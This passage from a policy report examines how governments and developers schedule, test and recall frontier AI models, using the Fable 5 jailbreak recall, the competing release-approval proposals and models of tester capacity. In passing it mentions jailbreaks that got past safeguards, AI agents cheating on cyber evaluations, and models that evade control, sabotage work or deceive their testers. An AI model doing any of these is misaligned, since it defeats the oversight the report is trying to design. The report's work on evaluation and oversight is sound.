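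Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an executive order stating that it created no power to require approval.

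#### Defenders and critics

The main argument for the order is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets it out: if officials believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is reasonable for a danger that might be severe and is spreading by the hour.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said they didn't have to. He added that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the pathway in the June executive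 order. That threat puts pressure on companies to follow the framework, even though it is formally voluntary.

The critics mostly accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after release, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk, so outsiders couldn't tell whether safety was the real motive. Several members of Congress objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could release hardly any models.

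#### A fast switch without rules

The recall worked technically. A company shut off a model it was offering worldwide within about seven hours of a letter, on a Friday evening. No drug regulator can do anything comparable, because packets of a drug stay in pharmacies and homes.

But Anthropic could not restrict foreigners' access, as the government had ordered, without cutting off Americans as well. The order also covered foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein had foreseen this problem for any control on the weights. A developer should be able to switch off a single function, or cut off a single country or group of customers, and should rehearse doing so. A withdrawal order should exempt the people fixing the fault.

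Some law may have permitted the recall, but nobody had said in advance which finding would end permission to deploy Fable, and the letter didn't set out what would restore it. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and could have agreed with Anthropic then on how to treat a later jailbreak.

Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging such a technique: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Commerce might have scored it differently, but with these criteria the two sides would have been arguing about the same question.

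### Who may stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal law in June 2026, and they disagree about who should decide whether a model is released. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain its response.

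OpenAI's plan emphasizes speed. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, after which the developer could release the model even if the evaluation wasn't finished. The developer could bring in private testers before or alongside CAISI, and clear thresholds would determine which later versions need a new evaluation. OpenAI also wants certified organizations to periodically assess security and the use of models inside companies. But no one grants permission to release a model under this plan, so approval can't be conditional or be withdrawn after a bad result.

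In an analysis with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) concludes that the evaluation would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases. The remaining pressure would come from liability for severe harm, which OpenAI mentions only as a principle. In September, OpenAI went further and asked for mandatory alignment evaluations that models would have to pass before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The requests listed in that article do not specify who would block the deployment of a model that failed.

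Anthropic (2026) published its own framework two days before the Commerce letter. It includes a power to block models among several "possible approaches", so it is less firm than some summaries suggest. An agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
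- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The third ground is the most relevant to short testing windows, because a developer that gave its evaluator only three days could face a ban on its next release. But Anthropic doesn't specify a minimum number of days, and the evaluator wouldn't have to finish before each release. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which comes out every six months, and at the current pace several models could appear between reports.

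Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court and might not be allowed to act on its own view of a model's risk. Kessler defended the Fable order by saying that the government had evaluated the danger itself, which would not be enough under these limits. For imminent dangers, the agency could impose a temporary measure that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. This seems the best idea in either document, because it lets the agency stop a model quickly on limited evidence but forces the government to produce better evidence soon.

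In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A letter like the one in June would no longer be enough, because the department would have to show the judge a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

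Safety advocates objected that this would also protect models that should be stopped. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they prefer the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, partly because Anthropic's draft makes a model much harder to block. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The advocates have a point about the word "imminent", because by the time lawyers can prove in court that a disaster is about to happen, the model has probably been on the market for a while.

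The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a developer's promises to reduce a risk legally binding and close the case, which is the nearest thing to a conditional approval in the Act. The developer still doesn't need permission to launch, and the Commission has no deadline for acting. The Next Web puts the Commission's enforcement team at 36 people.

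| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | When | Provisions on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | At any time | A legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Before the next release; after release in extreme cases | Fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary measures |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | Before or after release | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
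| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | Developers report incidents within 15 days |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | After release | No deadline for the Commission |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, is the only American proposal in the table that would require developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

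Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November. The bill for compulsory NSA reviews would restrict developers most before release, because they would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, and MeriTalk reports that substantial changes to a model would require a new review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the FRONTIER Act that may go ahead without its Republican co-author, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Until a law passes, an American developer that wants a conditional approval has to write the withdrawal power into its own contracts.

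### What a recall can't reach

Conditional approval, like a limited release, does not work for downloadable weights. The developer can take down the official copy, and a government can forbid companies to host others, but private copies stay in use. Any test that could change the decision to release the weights therefore has to come before publication.

Withdrawing a hosted model also leaves its answers in circulation. If a thousand accounts had each collected 500 answers a day from Fable 5, they would have had 2 million by the evening of the fourth day, when Anthropic shut the model off. A competitor could keep training its own model on those answers. Limits on bulk use during the first weeks reduce this risk, but they have to be in place from the first day.

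The knowledge users have gained from a model is the hardest thing to take back. An attacker who used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw after the model is withdrawn, while defenders lose a tool they could have used to find and repair it. The Mythos 5 partners, who used the model for defensive work, had to do without it for at least two weeks.

After a withdrawal, the developer should search its records for dangerous answers and warn the people who could be affected. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which makes such a search possible. But if someone discovers a serious jailbreak on day 40, the records from the first ten days will be gone.

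## Combining the designs in one release schedule

Before any of the designs were added, the hypothetical schedule had 55 working days of steps after training, while the developer's own launch work took 15. The table shows the schedule as the designs are added one at a time.

| Change to the schedule | Testing ends on day | Release delay, in working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55 | 40 |
| A standing access agreement removes 10 days | 45 | 30 |
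| A pre-agreed protocol removes another 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Checkpoint tests replace the 20 days of capability tests with 5 days of bridging, alongside the 10 days of safeguard tests | 15 | 0 |
| Rolling submission cuts the report and decision from 5 days to 2 | 12 | 0 |

Checkpoint testing saves the most time, but it depends on the first two designs. A tester without a contract can't get a checkpoint during training, and a bridging test means little if nobody has agreed on the margin.

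Rolling submission creates three spare days but doesn't bring this release forward, because the launch work still runs until day 15. The example leaves out propensity tests, which would run on the final model alongside the safeguard tests and add no time if they took ten days or less.

### When a test fails

Suppose the testers get past the cyber filters, and the decision on day 12 is not to release. The developer needs ten days for the repair, the testers need five to retest, and the new decision takes two:

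12 + 10 + 5 + 2 = day 29, so the delay is 29 − 15 = 14 working days

If the chance of failure is 30% and a failure delays release by 14 days, the expected delay is 0.30 × 14 = 4.2 days. That average is useful for comparing processes but not for planning a launch, because seven in ten models come out on time and three in ten come out 14 days late. If every retest also has a 30% chance of failure, and each failure adds another 14 days, the expected delay rises to 6 days.

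Rolling submission helps here. With five days for the report and decision each time, the failed model would come out on day 35, six days later.

Ten days is a reasonable guess for a new filter. Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service with a new filter 18 calendar days after the government's order, including the time spent on negotiations. A fault in the model's own behavior can take much longer to fix, because the propensity and safeguard tests must be repeated after more training. With 20 days of training and ten of retesting, testing would end on day 44 and the delay would be 29 days.

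The 30% figure is invented and may be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story in The Indian Express from May 2026. Its testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If any such gap counts as a failure, nearly every model fails. More models would pass if the pass mark were based on how long an attack takes to find, but planners should still expect one round of repair.

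Testers can shorten the delay by reporting a serious fault on the day they find it. If they find it on day 6 and the developer starts work immediately, the repair ends on day 16, the retest on day 21 and the decision on day 23. The delay falls from 14 days to 8. Testers should therefore start with the tests the model is most likely to fail.

### Why the schedule needs spare time

If a developer announces a launch for day 15, a "no" on day 12 leaves three days for a repair, a retest and a new decision, which together take 17. Everyone involved then knows that a "no" will postpone the launch by 14 working days.

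The pressure mainly affects borderline results, since most testers wouldn't hide a clear failure. Testers may have to decide whether a half-finished exploit counts as a success, or whether an attack that works on seven requests out of ten is general enough to matter. Either answer can be defensible, but one would delay the launch. Testers may also want access to the next model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

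Drug regulation provides some evidence that deadlines affect judgment. A 1992 law required the FDA to act on 90% of drug applications by set deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the agency's decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. This doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, since the hardest cases may both take the longest and have the most hidden risks. Outside AI testers are probably more exposed to this pressure than FDA reviewers, who don't depend on drug companies for their next contract.

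Daniel Carpenter, who also led an earlier study of the deadlines, told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve with more flexible timing and steady growth in the agency's resources. For an AI developer, flexible timing could mean announcing no date until the decision, or a range from day 15 to day 29. If the developer has to give a single date, day 29 leaves time for one repair and lowers the chance of missing the date from 30% to 9%, because both rounds of testing would have to fail.

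The Frontier Model Forum also recommends some flexibility in testing windows for unexpected findings. It notes that developers may separate the people who run the assessments from those who make the final decision, which protects the testers from direct pressure. This separation works best if the testers never have to defend the launch date.

### The queue for testers

So far the schedule has assumed that the testers are free when the model arrives. A simple queue shows how much depends on this. Suppose models arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, and one team can complete an average of μ tests per day. The team is busy for a share u = λ/μ of the time. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the average time from arrival to the end of the test as 1/(μ − λ). Subtracting the average length of the test, 1/μ, leaves the wait:

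average wait = 1/(μ − λ) − 1/μ = u/(1 − u) × average test length

When a testing team is busy half the time, each model waits an average of one test length. The average wait rises to four test lengths when the team is busy 80% of the time, nine at 90%, and 19 at 95%. It grows so fast because the team can't save idle days for later. When two models arrive together, the team can clear the backlog only in its next idle period, and a team that is almost always busy has few of those.

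If tests take ten working days and the team is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 40 working days, which would restore all the delay that the designs removed.

The formula overestimates the wait for testers who can book models in advance. If every test also took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. But bookings fail when training runs late, and competitors often launch close together, which makes the queue longer than random arrivals would.

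The designs also give the testers more work. In the example, adding the bridging test raises the testing per model from 30 days to 35. A testing team that was busy 80% of the time would be busy 93% of the time, and developers' average wait for it would rise from the length of four tests to the length of 14. Early testing can therefore shorten one developer's critical path while making other developers wait longer.

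Two testing teams can shorten waits by taking models from a single queue. If each team is busy 90% of the time, the average wait falls from the length of nine tests to about four. But both teams then need contracts, accounts and any required clearances for every developer, and embedded evaluators behind an information barrier can't easily join a shared queue.

### How much capacity there is

Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least 11 models between February and November 2026, counting products with the same weights once. Those ten months had about 210 working days. A team that gave each model the EU Code's 20 business days would have needed 220, so its backlog would have grown even without models from Google, Meta or anyone else. An institute with several teams has the same problem if each team has its own specialty, because the cyber team then has to test nearly every model.

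UK AISI is the largest of the government testers covered here. By its own figures, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for it on 24 October. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million loan. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. More money will help only after new staff have been hired, trained and, often, given security clearance.

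Computing may become the tighter limit. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a small computing budget can understate a model's ability. The institute estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14 when the budget per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). About 8% of the tasks in one cyber set needed at least 10 million tokens. In related work with the security company Irregular, the institute found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

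Large token budgets also take time to use. A protocol that requires 60 runs of 50 million tokens each needs 3 billion tokens. On a connection that allows 10 million tokens an hour, the runs would take 300 hours, or 12.5 days without a break, which is longer than all the safeguard tests in the schedule. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage cap and quickly reach the limit.

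Somebody then has to read the results, because a recorded success may not be a real one. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), makes a similar point about agents in general. A final check may show that an agent booked a flight correctly but miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

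New test tasks are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cyber benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 tasks could cost up to $2 million before anyone tests a model.

The AI Security Institute has released a tool that can shorten testing by stopping a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The parties have to write the stopping rule into the protocol, since otherwise someone could stop the test when the results suit them.

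Choosing which models get a full test probably saves more. If six of the 11 models got 20 days and the other five got five days each, the team would be busy for 145 of its 210 days, or 69% of the time. The formula then gives an average wait of a little over two tests.

### The designs compared

The last two rows use the version of the example in which safeguard tests take 20 days and the report takes five.

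| Design | Time saved | Assurance given up | What must exist first | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing access agreement | 10 days | Very little | A contract, approved security and a rehearsed connection | The parties renegotiate access for each model |
| Pre-agreed protocol | 10 days | Some, if the tests are out of date or miss an unlisted danger | Threats, pass marks and private tasks | The pass mark moves once the results are in |
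| Checkpoint testing with a bridging test | 20 days | Some, because a rise within the margin goes unnoticed | Access during training, a safety buffer and a margin | Bridging tests always pass, with only a few runs |
| Rolling submission | 3 days of testing time, or 6 days of delay after a failed test | Little, if someone judges the whole file | Reviewers who are free during training | Reviewers never reopen a claim |
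| Limited release | 10 days for the chosen group, none for everyone else | Some, because the group uses a model with unfinished tests | Selection criteria, monitoring and a way to cut off access | The group grows before the reports arrive |
| Conditional approval | 10 days for everyone | The most, because a serious fault reaches the whole public | A person with the power to withdraw, and tests already under way | The deadline moves and nothing happens |

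The first two designs are worth having for every model. The others depend on the worst thing an unfinished test might find.

### A minor update

An update is minor if its scores on automated tests stay within the agreed margin of the last fully tested version, and if it has no new tools or other changes that could create new ways to cause harm. The version number is a poor guide to whether an update is minor. The US government asked OpenAI to start with a limited release of GPT-5.6, despite the small change in number from GPT-5.5.

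For a minor update, the developer can combine the standing agreement, the existing protocol, a bridging test and a short round of safeguard tests. A rolling submission would add more work than it saves. If bridging takes three days, safeguard tests run at the same time and take five, and the decision takes two more, the process ends on day 7. If launch work takes 15 days, that leaves eight spare days, enough for four days of repair, two of retesting and a new decision.

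Conditional approval is acceptable here for low-stakes questions, such as how often the filters block harmless requests. An outside group doesn't need to test every update in full. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, which is a sensible use of scarce staff. But small updates can add up, so outside testers should check some updates chosen at random and repeat the full tests at least every six months if the developer keeps updating the model.

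### A model likely to cross a danger threshold

This model needs the first four designs together. Automated scores from checkpoints trigger the slow tests. Two outside teams should run those tests, because one team may miss an attack that the other finds. Reviewers track the safety case during training.

The developer can save the most time by assuming early that the model has the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that set up safeguards for the whole range of likely results, then continue detailed assessments during a limited deployment. The release then depends mainly on whether the safeguards work. The testers still need a capability result before the first partners get access, because the model may be more capable than the safeguards were designed for.

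In the example, the first decision comes on day 12 and vetted partners get the model on day 15. Everyone else should wait until at least day 29, while the second team attacks the repaired safeguards. The developer loses 14 working days of general sales even if the first round found nothing. That loss seems modest for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, and the wait removes most of the pressure on the day 12 decision.

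If the testers still get through on day 29, the limited release continues, because conditional approval would give the public a model that had just failed its most important test.

### A model with downloadable weights

Limited release and conditional approval drop out here, but the first four designs still work.

Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data as a safeguard. The AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that this worked well for open models that handle proteins, but that the safeguard did not necessarily survive further training. If a developer has done this, the testers should try to teach the model the missing material, besides removing its refusals and training it further on dangerous tasks.

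If this takes 20 days on the final weights and the decision takes two, the work ends on day 22 and the delay is seven working days. The developer should accept the delay. In the meantime, it can offer the model through its own servers once the hosted version has passed its safeguard tests.

An open-weight model needs a larger safety buffer than a hosted one, because people will keep improving the tools around the weights for years and the developer can't respond by tightening a filter. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, and publishing early takes that time away from them. The argument that the dangerous ability will soon be available anyway can be fair, but only when equally capable weights are already public.

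### Tests that must come before release

Testing after release helps only if someone can notice the harm and stop it while it is still small. The Frontier Model Forum says that being able to change a deployment quickly helps with risks that grow gradually, but much less with sudden, severe harm. For example, a developer can use a monthly report on fraud to improve a filter, but a report that the model helped someone release a pathogen would come too late to prevent the release.

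The following tests should therefore never move after release:

- Capability tests for biological, chemical and other weapons that could kill many people, and for severe cyberattacks. One successful user may be enough, and withdrawing the model doesn't remove what that user has learned.
- Tests of the safeguards that are supposed to block those same abilities. If the safety case depends on a filter, an untested filter leaves it without support.
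- Tests of whether the model evades control, sabotages work or deceives its testers. These have to come before wide use inside the company.
- The bridging test. If it comes after release, the developer doesn't know whether its other results describe the model people are using.
- For downloadable weights, any test that could change the decision to publish.

Tests of wrongly blocked requests, ordinary spam and effects that appear only with millions of users can continue after release, and some of them can't produce useful results before then. The parties should agree in the protocol, before training ends, on which tests must finish before release and which can continue after it. If a developer waits until the week before launch to propose moving a test, the person deciding should assume that the schedule is the reason and refuse.
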